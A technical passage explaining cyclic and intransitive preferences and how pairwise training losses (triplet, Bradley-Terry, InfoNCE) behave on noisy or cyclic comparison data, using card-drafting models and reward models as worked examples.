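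Birnbaum's model gave convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, with estimated shares of 51%, 34% and 38% of students. The average share for this type of cycle across all the sets was 18%. The 51% is uncertain because the model fitted that set poorly, though the repeated answers support a substantial share. The students with these cycles preferred X to Z, Z to the certain £10, and the certain £10 to X. Choosing the likelier winner would produce the reverse cycle, so the rule that inspired Butler and Pogrebna's gambles does not explain the cycles they produced.

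People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference, so response times offer another way to separate preferences from errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, infer that a person prefers A to B if, for every time limit, the person chose A within that limit at least as often as B, and more often for at least one limit. This inference assumes that errors average to zero and that stronger preferences always produce faster choices, but it does not depend on the exact form of the errors.

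They applied the method to two earlier experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. It could determine all the preferences around a possible cycle in 21% of cases in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of the cases it could determine, 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were real cycles for the average person. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one. This is the reverse of Tversky's pattern, since the participant preferred the better chance when comparing neighbouring gambles and the larger prize when comparing the two extremes.

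Reviews of attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment disagree as well. *Risky decision making*, a study of whether people simplify gambles before choosing, lists three later studies that did not reproduce the original pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a violation, since people whose rankings change but are always transitive can still violate weak stochastic transitivity. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, attribute the conflicting conclusions to differences in how researchers model variability in choices.

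Some people do seem to have cyclic preferences for some gambles, but nearly all these experiments used gambles chosen to provoke cycles. The rates of cycles they found are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often a player's preferences between ordinary cards form a cycle. The gambles that provoked cycles best offered a trade-off between two clear attributes, such as prize and chance of winning. Cards have such trade-offs too, for example between strength and cost, so preferences between cards could also form cycles.

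### Cyclic majorities of consistent people

Training data for preference models usually come from many people, and pooling their choices can create a cycle even if each person has a perfectly consistent ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with three people who rate three possible answers from a language model:

| Answer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
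|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Person 1 ranks the answers C, A, B, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them A, B, C. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle. Averaging the ratings does not help choose an answer, because each answer averages 5.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The three people correspond to the advisor's three teaching days. A model that received the person's identity as part of the context could give each person a separate set of scores and reproduce all nine preferences. Any ranking that a model produces from the prompt alone must contradict at least one majority.

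Three people can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. The majorities form a cycle in only 12 of these (5.6%), when the three people hold different rankings that are rotations of one another. Real people agree more than random rankings do, which usually makes cycles rarer. Cycles are most likely where people weigh several qualities differently, such as accuracy, brevity and tone.

The example by Munos and colleagues is constructed, so it does not show how often cycles occur among real annotators, the people companies pay to compare answers. Rates from gambling experiments are no substitute. If annotators compare only one pair of answers per prompt, the data cannot contain a cycle. If each annotator ranks several answers at once, no individual's ranking can contain a cycle, but the majority preferences still can. Measuring the rate requires comparisons of all three pairs among three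 answers, with enough judgements of each pair to estimate the majority preference.

Even then, a raw count of cycles can mislead. If three annotators judge every pair by tossing a coin, their majority preferences over any three items will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that small samples easily produce false majority cycles when people are nearly indifferent. Cycles can also arise if each pair goes to a single annotator. If one of the three people in the table is drawn at random for each pair, the recorded preferences will form a cycle a third of the time, even though no one person's preferences are cyclic. Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again would therefore help to identify the cause of a cycle.

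Draft records are pooled in the same way. Players who hold the same cards may have different plans for their decks, so their majority preferences could form a cycle even if every player follows a consistent plan.

### A clear order with inconsistent probabilities

Pooled choices can also follow a clear order and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, discuss a survey by Kaufman and colleagues in which people judged the shapes of legislative districts in the United States. In each question, respondents saw two districts and picked the more compact one. For three of the districts, the results were:

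- A over B: 100%
- B over C: 67%
- A over C: 70%

Most people choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The strong form fails because it requires everyone to choose A over C, and only 70% do. The moderate form holds because it requires at least 67%.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot come close to these figures because it multiplies odds. Even if the figure for A over B were only 99%, combining it with the 67% for B over C would put A over C at about 99.5%. A model with one score per district gets the order right but makes the probability of choosing A over C far too high.

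These results can arise without any respondent having cyclic preferences. If 67% of people rank the districts A, B, C, 3% rank them A, C, B, and 30% rank them C, A, B, their choices match all three percentages exactly. Everyone then agrees that A is more compact than B, but people disagree about where C belongs.

Bower and Balzano prefer another explanation, in which respondents judge different pairs by different features. A visibly differs from both B and C in how convex its outline is, so people rely on that feature when comparing A with either one. B and C are similarly convex, so people have to weigh all the other features. In their model, a single ranking based on all the features underlies every choice, but each comparison uses only the few features on which the two options differ most.

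This rule can produce cycles. Suppose three options have the following values on three equally important features, and people use only the feature with the largest difference:

| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A beats B on feature 1, B beats C on feature 2, and C beats A on feature 3. Each option's value on a feature is fixed, but the feature that decides the comparison depends on which two options are compared. The three percentages for the districts fit both this explanation and a mixture of rankings, so we cannot determine from them which is right.

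### Effects of the other options on offer

If a rival can change how people judge an option, so can a third option. Research on this subject often uses "context" to mean the set of options on offer, whereas in drafting the context is the cards already held. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes three well-known effects of the offered set.

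The *attraction effect* occurs when adding a slightly worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two trips that both include free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. If we add a trip to London without the coffee, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%.

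No mixture of fixed rankings can produce this result. An option added to a ranking can take first place itself, but it can never move another option up to first place, so the share for London with coffee could only stay at 30% or fall. Butler and Pogrebna found a similar result with real money. When students chose between only the certain £10 and gamble Z, they took the £10 35.5% of the time. When they ranked the £10 together with X and Z, they put it first 48.5% of the time.

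The *similarity effect* occurs when two similar options divide their supporters. Suppose a pack contains a blue card and a red card, and 60% of players with a certain deck take the blue one. If we add a second, almost identical blue card, the blue supporters may split evenly, so that each blue card gets 30% and the red one still gets 40%. The red card is now the most popular, although nobody has changed their mind about blue and red. A mixture of fixed rankings can produce this effect.

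A model that scores each card from the deck alone cannot reproduce either effect. In the similarity example, it must rank the blue card above the red one in both packs, so it gets the most popular pick wrong in one of them. If it turns scores into probabilities as the InfoNCE loss does, the ratio between the original two cards stays at 60 to 40. If the new card has the same score as the first blue card, the model predicts 37.5% for each blue card and 25% for the red one.

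The *compromise effect* is a preference for the middle option. People may choose a cheap, basic product over a better, more expensive one, but switch to the better one when an even more expensive luxury version appears.

A drafter can also have sensible reasons to consider the rest of the pack. With eight players, a pack of 15 cards comes back after eight picks with seven cards left. If the full pack holds one good red card and two similar blue ones, a player who wants both colours might take the red card first and hope that one of the blue cards returns. If the pack holds only one blue card, the same player might take that first. The drafting studies did not test for such effects, so their results do not show how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring them.

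### Scores that depend on the offered set

A model can represent these effects if an option's score depends on the other options. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two designs. *First Evaluate Then Aggregate* (FETA) scores each option against every other option separately, then combines the results. *First Aggregate Then Evaluate* (FATE) embeds all the options, combines the embeddings into a summary of the set, and scores each option together with that summary.

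In the first design, suppose the model scores Paris at 0.7 against either London trip, and scores London with coffee at 0.3 against Paris and 1 against London without coffee. If only Paris and London with coffee are on offer, Paris leads by 0.7 to 0.3. With all three trips on offer, London with coffee averages (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65 and Paris still averages 0.7, so Paris leads by only 0.05. For a pack of 15 cards, this design needs 210 scores, one for each card against each of the other 14, while the second design needs 15 embeddings and 15 scores.

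With either design, the ranking within a given set still contains no cycle. But each pair of options is its own set, so the model may score A above B when only those two are on offer, B above C when only those two are, and C above A when only those two are. It can therefore reproduce the cycles in the gambling experiments, where people saw two options at a time.

De Peuter and colleagues developed a model that assumes people have only a rough sense of each option's value but can also compare options attribute by attribute. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, so people raise their estimate of London with coffee when both are offered. Their underlying preferences stay the same, and only their estimates depend on which options are offered.

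They compared several models on four sets of human choices. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly it predicts the choices, so lower is better. The *linear context logit* lets the importance of each feature depend on the average features of the available options, and the combined model adds this dependence to the model of human judgement.

| Choices | Bradley-Terry | Salient features | Linear context logit | Combined model |
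|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 |
| District compactness | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 99,147 |

The best model in each row improves on Bradley-Terry by between 2% and 6%. The researchers who collected the hotel and property data designed the offered sets to produce these effects, so the gains might be smaller with ordinary sets. Bower and Balzano's model (the salient features column) did no better than Bradley-Terry, even on the compactness data they used to motivate it.

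The gain from the linear context logit on the compactness data is also weaker evidence than it seems. Those choices involve only two districts at a time, and the Bradley-Terry model in this comparison used a score that is linear in the features. Suppose there is a single feature with values x and y for the two options, and its weight is w plus a times their average. The gap between the options is then

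(w + a(x + y)/2)(x − y) = (wx + ax²/2) − (wy + ay²/2)

This is a difference between two scores, each computed from one option alone. With one feature, the rival's apparent influence therefore comes from a score that is nonlinear in that feature, which a neural network could learn without the rival as an input. With several features, part of the shift may not reduce to separate scores, and only that part can produce a cycle.

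## What training recovers from noisy or cyclic choices

When people's choices conflict, a model that scores each option separately cannot fit all of them, and the training loss determines which ones it fits. To isolate the effect of the loss, we can assume unlimited data and replace the network with freely adjustable scores or distances for a single context.

### One pair of options

Suppose players with a certain deck choose card A over card B with probability p. Let Δ be A's distance from the anchor minus B's, so Δ is negative when the model prefers A. Each player who picks A adds a triplet loss of max(m + Δ, 0), and each player who picks B adds max(m − Δ, 0). While Δ lies between −m and m, both expressions are positive or zero, and the expected loss is

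p(m + Δ) + (1 − p)(m − Δ) = m + (2p − 1)Δ

If p is above one half, this loss falls steadily as A moves closer to the anchor than B, until Δ reaches −m. Beyond that point, picks of A add nothing to the loss, while picks of B add more and more, so the loss rises again. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap equals the margin, whether 51% or 99% of players choose A.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which does depend on the size of the majority. Squaring the triplet loss has a similar effect, because the best gap then becomes m(2p − 1). With m = 1, A's best lead over B is:

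| Players choosing A | Triplet loss | Squared triplet loss | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

Distances trained with the triplet loss therefore don't measure how strongly people prefer one option. They can still reflect some of that strength, because the slope of the loss is 2p − 1. The slope is 49 times as steep for a 99% majority as for a 51% majority, so training tends to favor the larger majority when the two conflict, and the larger majority reaches its full gap sooner.

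Bertram and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the exact margin was not critical. The formula suggests the same, since a different m only rescales the best distances, provided the embedding space has room for them. With their later InfoNCE loss, the target is the log-odds instead. Cosines can differ by at most 2, but the learned factor τ multiplies them, so the model can still represent a gap of 4.6.

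### Three options with a clear order

With three options, the triplet loss can fail to recover even a clear order. Suppose players choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 65% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common in the data. For each pair on its own, the loss is lowest when the preferred option leads by 1. But if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the 35% of choices that favor C over A add more loss as A's lead grows from 1 to 2.

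The average loss is lowest, at 0.83, when A is ahead by 1 and B and C are at the same distance. Spacing all three cards 1 apart gives 0.92. The model therefore does not learn the order of B and C, even though a majority prefers B and the data are unlimited. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices with leads of 0.41 for A over B and 0.20 for B over C. The triplet loss also separates all three cards if the majorities are large enough, such as 80%, 80% and 94%.

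Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, studied the problem of ranking positive items above negative ones when each item has its own probability of being labelled positive. If exactly one item in a pair is positive, the probability that it is a given item follows the Bradley-Terry formula. They showed that minimising the hinge loss, which has the same form as the triplet loss, can fail to give the best ranking even with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores. The logistic loss used in Bradley-Terry training and the squared hinge loss always give the best ranking under the same conditions. Their proof covers convex losses that never increase with the positive item's lead in score, slope downwards at a lead of zero and have no corner. This excludes the hinge loss, which has a corner where it reaches zero.

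A margin can still be useful when the scores come from a network. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider pairs of answers so similar that no network of a given kind can separate their scores by much. Suppose the largest possible gap is 0.001 and everyone prefers the first answer. A model that gives both answers the same score has a logistic loss of 0.6931, while the best possible model has a loss of 0.6926. A loss close to the best possible therefore does not show that the model ranks the answers correctly.

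Mohri and Zhong prove that, without a margin, standard losses give no useful guarantee for such networks. Their proof puts all the data on one nearly inseparable pair, so it describes the worst case, not how often trained networks make this mistake. They also warn against using the same margin everywhere, because it forces a model to separate answers that mean the same thing. Their method uses a larger margin for answers that differ more in meaning.

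### A cycle of two-thirds majorities

Now suppose two thirds of players choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C and two thirds choose C over A, as can happen when each player has a consistent ranking but the rankings differ. Write a, b and c for the three distances to the anchor. The gaps are a − b, b − c and c − a, and they always add up to zero. Since 2p − 1 is 1/3 for every pair, the average triplet loss is

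m + (1/9)[(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a)] = m

The loss is the same for all six orders of the three cards, and for a three-way tie, as long as the three distances are within m of one another. Any wider spacing has a higher loss. Individual triplets still move the cards during training, but these movements cancel on average. The final order therefore depends on the network's initial weights, the sequence of examples and the side effects of training on other decks. Two networks trained on the same choices could learn opposite transitive rankings.

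The only best fit for Bradley-Terry training here gives all three cards the same score. At the best fit, each card's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Card A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, which adds up to 1, and equal scores predict the same total, 1/2 + 1/2. The loss is then log 2, or 0.693 per pair, while a model that predicted the true two thirds would have a loss of 0.637. The difference of 0.057 arises because scores cannot represent this cycle.

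The order A, B, C agrees with two thirds of the choices on two pairs and one third on the other, so it matches 5/9 of all choices. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B match the same share, but the other three match only 4/9. A pairwise model that can represent cycles matches 2/3 of choices. The triplet loss is the same for all six orders, so it cannot make training favour the better three.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce a set of probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the two-thirds cycle, the log-odds are 0.69 for each comparison and sum to 2.08. Choices can also violate this condition without a majority cycle. In the earlier example, with 90% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for A over C, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 3.18.

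Scores can pass the test and still measure something other than quality. If people systematically favour familiar formats or short answers, the scores can reproduce that preference exactly, and the model will count that preference as part of an answer's quality.

### Small samples

With limited data, the recorded majority may differ from the true one. If 55% of players prefer A to B, five recorded comparisons show a majority for B 41% of the time. With 101 comparisons the figure is still about 16%, and with 1,001 it falls below 0.1%. The fitted ranking is always transitive, even when it places B above A.

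Small samples can also create false cycles. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. If we record five independent comparisons of each pair, the three recorded majorities form a cycle about 22% of the time. A pairwise model that reproduces the sample would learn such a cycle, while a model that gives each option a single score cannot represent it.

Smoothing can make the ranking more accurate, because a score combines evidence from many comparisons. Suppose we also compare A and B five times each with 13 other cards whose strength lies halfway between them. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, A beats each of these cards 52.5% of the time and B beats each 47.5% of the time. Ranking A and B by total wins, as Bradley-Terry training does when all pairs are equally common, is right about 73% of the time, while the majority in their five direct comparisons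 is right only 59% of the time. Smoothing helps here because A's and B's results against other cards are evidence of how they compare with each other, which isn't true in a real cycle.

Pairs with similar scores are the hardest to learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained networks on simulated choices from two sets of scores that ranked the options identically. They spaced one set evenly, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. With few comparisons, the networks recovered the ranking much more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, especially for the closest pairs. The advantage shrank with more data.

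Draft data are also sparse in that most decks are rare after the first few picks, so the network must rely on choices made with decks it treats as similar. The probability p in the formulas above is then an average over those decks, and players with different decks may disagree for good reasons.

### The closest model that uses scores

For Bradley-Terry training, Pukdee and colleagues describe exactly what the model learns when no set of scores fits. Let p be the true probability of choosing one option over another and q the model's probability. The expected loss on that pair is

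−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This equals the loss of a perfect prediction plus the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from p to q, a measure of how badly q approximates p:

D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero only if q equals p. The model cannot change the loss of a perfect prediction, so training minimises the average divergence. With unlimited data and successful optimisation, training finds the closest set of probabilities that scores can produce. For the two-thirds cycle, the divergence on each pair is D(2/3, 1/2) = 0.057, which is the excess loss found above.

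The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights do not affect the result if scores can fit all the choices exactly, but they do in a cycle. Doubling the number of comparisons between A and B in the two-thirds cycle breaks the tie and produces the order A, C, B. Doubling those between B and C instead produces B, A, C. Each order agrees with only one of the three majorities. The ranking therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, even when nobody's preferences have changed.

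To test the theorem, Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices among 16 items, which served as both contexts and options. One network embedded both, and an option's true score was the cosine between its embedding and the context's. They then trained networks of the same design on two kinds of data. The first followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the second, they added up to 20 three-way cycles per context, so no scores could fit the data exactly. They kept each option's total number of wins the same, so the original scores were still the closest fit.

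The table shows their results. True scores ranged from −1 to 1, and the probability errors are in percentage points.

| Training comparisons | Score error, no added cycles | Score error, added cycles | Probability error, no added cycles | Probability error, added cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

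The networks recovered the scores about equally well from both kinds of data. Their probabilities were three to four points worse when the data contained added cycles, and more data did not eliminate this difference. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it does not show that cycles leave rankings unharmed in general. The networks could still recover the scores because the added cycles were balanced, and people's choices may deviate from a sensible set of scores in unbalanced ways.

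Pukdee and colleagues also identify a condition under which scores always fit the comparisons. For each context, the chosen and rejected options must be drawn independently, each from its own distribution. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the chosen distribution to its probability in the rejected one. If an answer makes up 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. The condition fails in their example, where someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. It also fails in drafting, because both cards in a triplet come from the same pack. Scores may still fit such data, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

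### Hidden context and the Borda count

When every pair is equally common, the closest fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to the other options. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for Bradley-Terry training in a study of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as a drafter's plan for the deck.

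Predicted and actual wins must match. Let F(t) be the predicted number of wins for an option with score t, which is the sum of its win probabilities against every option, counting one half for itself. F is the same function for all options and increases with t, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and complete freedom in choosing the scores. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists. Pairs in draft data are not drawn uniformly, because some cards appear together and get picked more often than others.

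Ranking by Borda count can give an order that nobody holds. Suppose 40% of players with a certain deck rank three cards in the order A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which is a cycle. On average, players prefer A to 1.2 of the other two cards, C to 1.0 and B to 0.8, so the model ranks the cards A, C, B.

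The fitted scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts the 60% majorities for B over C and for C over A. It matches only 53% of the choices, while the order A, B, C would match 60%. The scores also imply that 57% of players prefer A to C, when only 40% do. Training can produce an order that matches fewer choices because it fits the observed probabilities as closely as possible, rather than maximizing the number of matches.

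*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) proposes a model that keeps the information lost in scores by splitting the comparisons into a part that follows a ranking and a part that runs in cycles. In the example, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B and 0.41 for each of the other two majorities. We can take the average, 0.73, as the strength of the cycle and subtract it from all three. The remainders are 0.65, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero, so scores can reproduce them. They give the order A, C, B again. But the cyclic part is larger than any of the remainders, which suggests that the ranking describes these choices poorly.

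Borda counts also don't reflect how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a slight improvement for most users and a serious loss for those who need it. If users could rate answers on a common scale, a model fitted to the ratings by least squares would recover the average rating, which does reflect the size of each gain and loss.

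### What the embedding discards and what no score can fit

So far each option has had its own score. In a network, options with the same embedding must share a score, which is another source of error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the two sources of error for reward models. In the paper's setup, a *scoring head* turns the embedding of a prompt and an answer into a score.

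Let p be the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs of answers that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. If q is the model's probability, the average excess loss is exactly

average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q)

Dong and colleagues call the first term the *embedding loss*. It measures the differences in preference that the embedding erases. The second is the *agreement cost*, which measures how far the scores are from fitting the averaged preferences that remain.

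The two-thirds cycle shows how loss can move from one term to the other. An embedding that distinguishes all three answers has no embedding loss, but the best scores are equal, so the agreement cost is 0.057 per pair. Suppose a coarser embedding merges A and C. Two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so on average the merged answer ties with B. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and no longer shows the cycle, but the embedding loss is now 0.057 and the total is unchanged.

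Dong and colleagues argue that finer embeddings reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles, so an embedding of intermediate size may be best. They tested this on simulated choices and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot answers. For the real data, they used two pretrained networks to embed the text of each item. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

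If a finer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, an ideal scoring head can discard the added detail and give every answer the same score as before. The lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. An intermediate optimum must come from a restriction on the head or from the way it is trained.

The theorem covers only heads whose scores give each pair a probability no further from one half than p̃. This limit depends on the embedding, so a finer embedding can exclude scores that a coarser one allowed. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A₁ to B, and people are evenly split between A₂ and B. If the embedding merges A₁ and A₂, the average preference for them over B is 70%, and the head may score both 0.85 above B. Once a finer embedding separates them, A₂ and B must have equal scores, so the earlier solution is no longer allowed.

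The restriction can exclude the best scores when no scores fit the averaged preferences exactly. In the survey of legislative districts, for example, 70% of people chose A over C. With equal numbers of comparisons of all three pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A an 85% chance against C, which violates the restriction. Dong and colleagues call the restriction mild because scores that fit the averaged preferences exactly always satisfy it, but the theorem is about preferences that scores cannot fit.

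The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the loss, and the bound can rise without the loss rising. When Dong and colleagues combine their bounds on the two terms, the result rises steadily as the embedding error falls, so it has no minimum at an intermediate size.

In the experiments, the higher total loss with finer embeddings probably comes from the fitting. For the simulated data, each finer embedding kept all the information in the coarser ones, so its total loss could not have been higher if the scores were fully optimised, apart from errors in estimating it. According to the appendix, Dong and colleagues gave each group of indistinguishable answers one score and fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps. Finer embeddings have more groups, so training may have stopped further from the best scores.

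They ran a second version of the experiments with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this version, they took the scores implied by a fixed language model and averaged them within each group, without refitting anything. The results therefore show how well that model's scores fit at each level of detail, not the best fit that any model could achieve.

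Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the head together need not find the best balance. In their analysis, each round of training shifts the data towards answers with high scores. This process can settle only if all the remaining answers have the same score, because otherwise the next round would shift the data again. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased. The result does not apply to a model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons, such as the card models.

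A smaller embedding can predict new choices better than a larger one if the larger one learns accidental patterns in its training data. Dong and colleagues evaluated the scores on the same preferences they used to fit them, so their experiments do not measure this.

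## Rankings of options that were never compared

A model that scores every option also ranks pairs of options that never appear together in its training data. In 2021, Bertram and colleagues ranked the cards this way, using each card's distance from the embedding of the empty deck. The table shows where eight cards came in this ranking, in two expert rankings and in a ranking by first-pick rate, which is the share of players who took a card when it was in their first pack.

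| Card | Rarity | Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | First-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spit Flame | Rare | 1 | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| Leonin Warleader | Rare | 2 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Goblin Trashmaster | Rare | 3 | 51 | 112 | 32 |
| Ajani, Adversary of Tyrants | Mythic | 4 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Djinn of Wishes | Rare | 5 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Murder | Uncommon | 12 | 21 | 9 | 39 |
| Tezzeret, Artifice Master | Mythic | 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
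| Resplendent Angel | Mythic | 30 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The distances agree well with the first-pick rates. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.74, which means that, ignoring ties, they put 87% of pairs in the same order. But the model puts Goblin Trashmaster far above its place in the other rankings and Resplendent Angel far below.

A pack holds eleven Common cards, three Uncommon cards and one card that is either Rare or Mythic, so players never choose between two Rare or Mythic cards. Seven of the eight cards in the table are Rare or Mythic, so players could compare only seven of its 28 pairs, those that include the eighth card, Murder.

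Bertram and colleagues point out that a drafting program never has to make the missing choices either. Errors on these pairs therefore do not affect its picks and matter only to someone who uses the list to rate cards. The model's 84% accuracy on held-out picks is not evidence that it ranks these pairs correctly.

### Why the triplet loss leaves the order open

Transitivity determines the order of some pairs that were never compared. But if players prefer both A and B to C and have never compared A with B, either order of A and B is consistent with transitivity.

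The strength of the preferences could still help rank two cards that were never compared. Suppose players take A over a common card C 99.9% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then puts A 6.9 above C and B 1.4 above C, so it ranks A above B by 5.5. The triplet loss is lowest when A and B are both above C by exactly the margin, so they tie.

If players never refuse A or B, the two cards no longer have to tie. Suppose the strongest common card is at a distance of 3 from the anchor and the margin is 1. The loss is then zero whenever A and B are both within 2 of the anchor, so distances of 0.5 for A and 1.9 for B give the same loss as the reverse.

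In a trained network, the order of two such cards depends on the initial weights and on triplets from other decks. Only 14 of a player's 315 triplets, about 4%, have the empty deck as their anchor. Bertram and colleagues suggest that card frequency also affects the ranking. Rare cards appear in packs more often than Mythic ones, so the network is trained on more examples of players picking them, and four of its top five cards are Rare. The researchers propose training the network on more Mythic examples or adding information about the cards.

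Missing comparisons do not explain every error. The model ranks Murder 18 places above Resplendent Angel, although the two can appear in the same pack. Players who found the Angel in their first pack took it 99.87% of the time, so they almost certainly preferred it to Murder. The network trained on less than a quarter of the data, so it may not have learned this preference.

First-pick rates are also an imperfect standard. Each first pack contains exactly one Rare or Mythic card, so drafters always choose between Murder, an Uncommon, and one of these cards, but never between two of them. An Uncommon card will therefore have a lower first-pick rate than an equally strong Rare one. This may be why both experts and the model rank Murder well above 39th, its place by first-pick rate.

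### The comparison graph

In a *comparison graph*, each option is a point, and a line joins two options if at least one comparison involves both. In the graph for drafting, no line joins two Rare or Mythic cards, but many paths connect them through Common and Uncommon cards.

If the graph of comparisons has separate parts, the data don't show how options in different parts compare. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time and C over D 70% of the time, but no one compares A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the predictions for the observed pairs, but it can reverse the order of A and C. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, warns that scores from different domains are not comparable if the training data compare items only within each domain.

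Separate scores for each option also require a stronger condition. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, a path of arrows must lead from each option to every other. An option that never loses breaks this condition, and raising its score always improves the Bradley-Terry fit. Two undefeated options would both have infinite scores, and the data would not determine their order.

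A graph can also be connected but only weakly. Statisticians measure how strongly a graph is connected with the *algebraic connectivity*, λ. Suppose we give each option a number, with the numbers averaging zero and their squares adding up to 1. For each comparison, we square the difference between the two options' numbers, and we add up these squares over all comparisons. λ is the smallest possible total. The numbers represent possible errors in the options' scores, so a small λ means that some pattern of errors would hardly show in the comparisons.

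Suppose we can make six comparisons among A, B and C. Comparing each pair twice gives λ = 6. If we instead compare A with B three times and B with C three times, λ = 3, because the data link A and C only through B.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved that the largest error in any Bradley-Terry score is, with high probability, at most

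C κ (log n)^(3/2) / √λ

Here n is the number of options, C is a constant and κ is the exponential of the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that λ is large enough relative to κ and n. Adding comparisons can never reduce λ, so it can only improve the bound.

Yang and Ma illustrated this with votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from language models. They resampled votes on 30 models, adding comparisons either only within fixed groups of three models or between random pairs. With 1,650 comparisons in total, every model had 110 in both designs, but the median λ was 8.0 for the fixed groups and 95.0 for the random pairs. The random pairs also gave smaller errors, measured against scores fitted to a separate fifth of the votes.

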